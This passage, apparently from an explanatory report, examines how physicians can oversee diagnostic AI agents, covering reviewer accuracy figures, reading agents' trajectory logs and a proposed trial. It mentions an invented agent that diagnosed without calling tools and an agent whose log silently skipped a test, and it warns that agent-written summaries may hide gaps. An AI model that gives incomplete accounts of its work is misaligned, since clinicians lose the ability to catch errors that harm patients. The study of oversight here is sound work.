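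Good oversight also requires physicians to recognize when the agent is wrong. In the MIRA comparison, there were 66 cases where only one of MIRA and the board-certified physicians made the right diagnosis, and MIRA was right in 48 of them. A physician who always overruled MIRA would have lost those 48 correct diagnoses and gained 18. A reviewer who always kept the right diagnosis when either had found it would have raised MIRA's accuracy from 87.8% to 93.6%. That reviewer would still have been wrong in the 20 cases where neither had found it.

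### Would reading the trajectory help?

In principle, the log helps a reviewer choose well. For the invented agent B, which diagnosed pancreatitis without calling a tool, the reviewer would only need to see that the log was empty. But in CliniCARE-Bench's liver case, the reviewer would have to notice that one test was missing from a long list of genuine results.

Time is another obstacle, since the median visit in the Penda trial lasted 11 minutes and PhysicianBench's clinicians needed about 20 minutes to review a single task. A busy doctor would therefore want a summary, but if the agent writes it, the summary may not mention the gap that matters. A program could instead list the standard tests for the proposed diagnosis and mark those whose results the agent never opened. The list would take seconds to read, but it would only catch missed tests that someone had thought to include.

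Neither the MIRA study nor the Penda trial measured whether a readable log helps. A direct test would give clinicians the same cases and the agent's diagnosis, either alone, with its explanation, or with its log, and would deliberately include some wrong diagnoses. It should count the errors clinicians catch and the correct diagnoses they overturn. For example, if an agent is right in 889 of 1,000 cases, a reviewer who corrects 30% of its errors but overturns 5% of its correct diagnoses fixes 33 errors and introduces 44.
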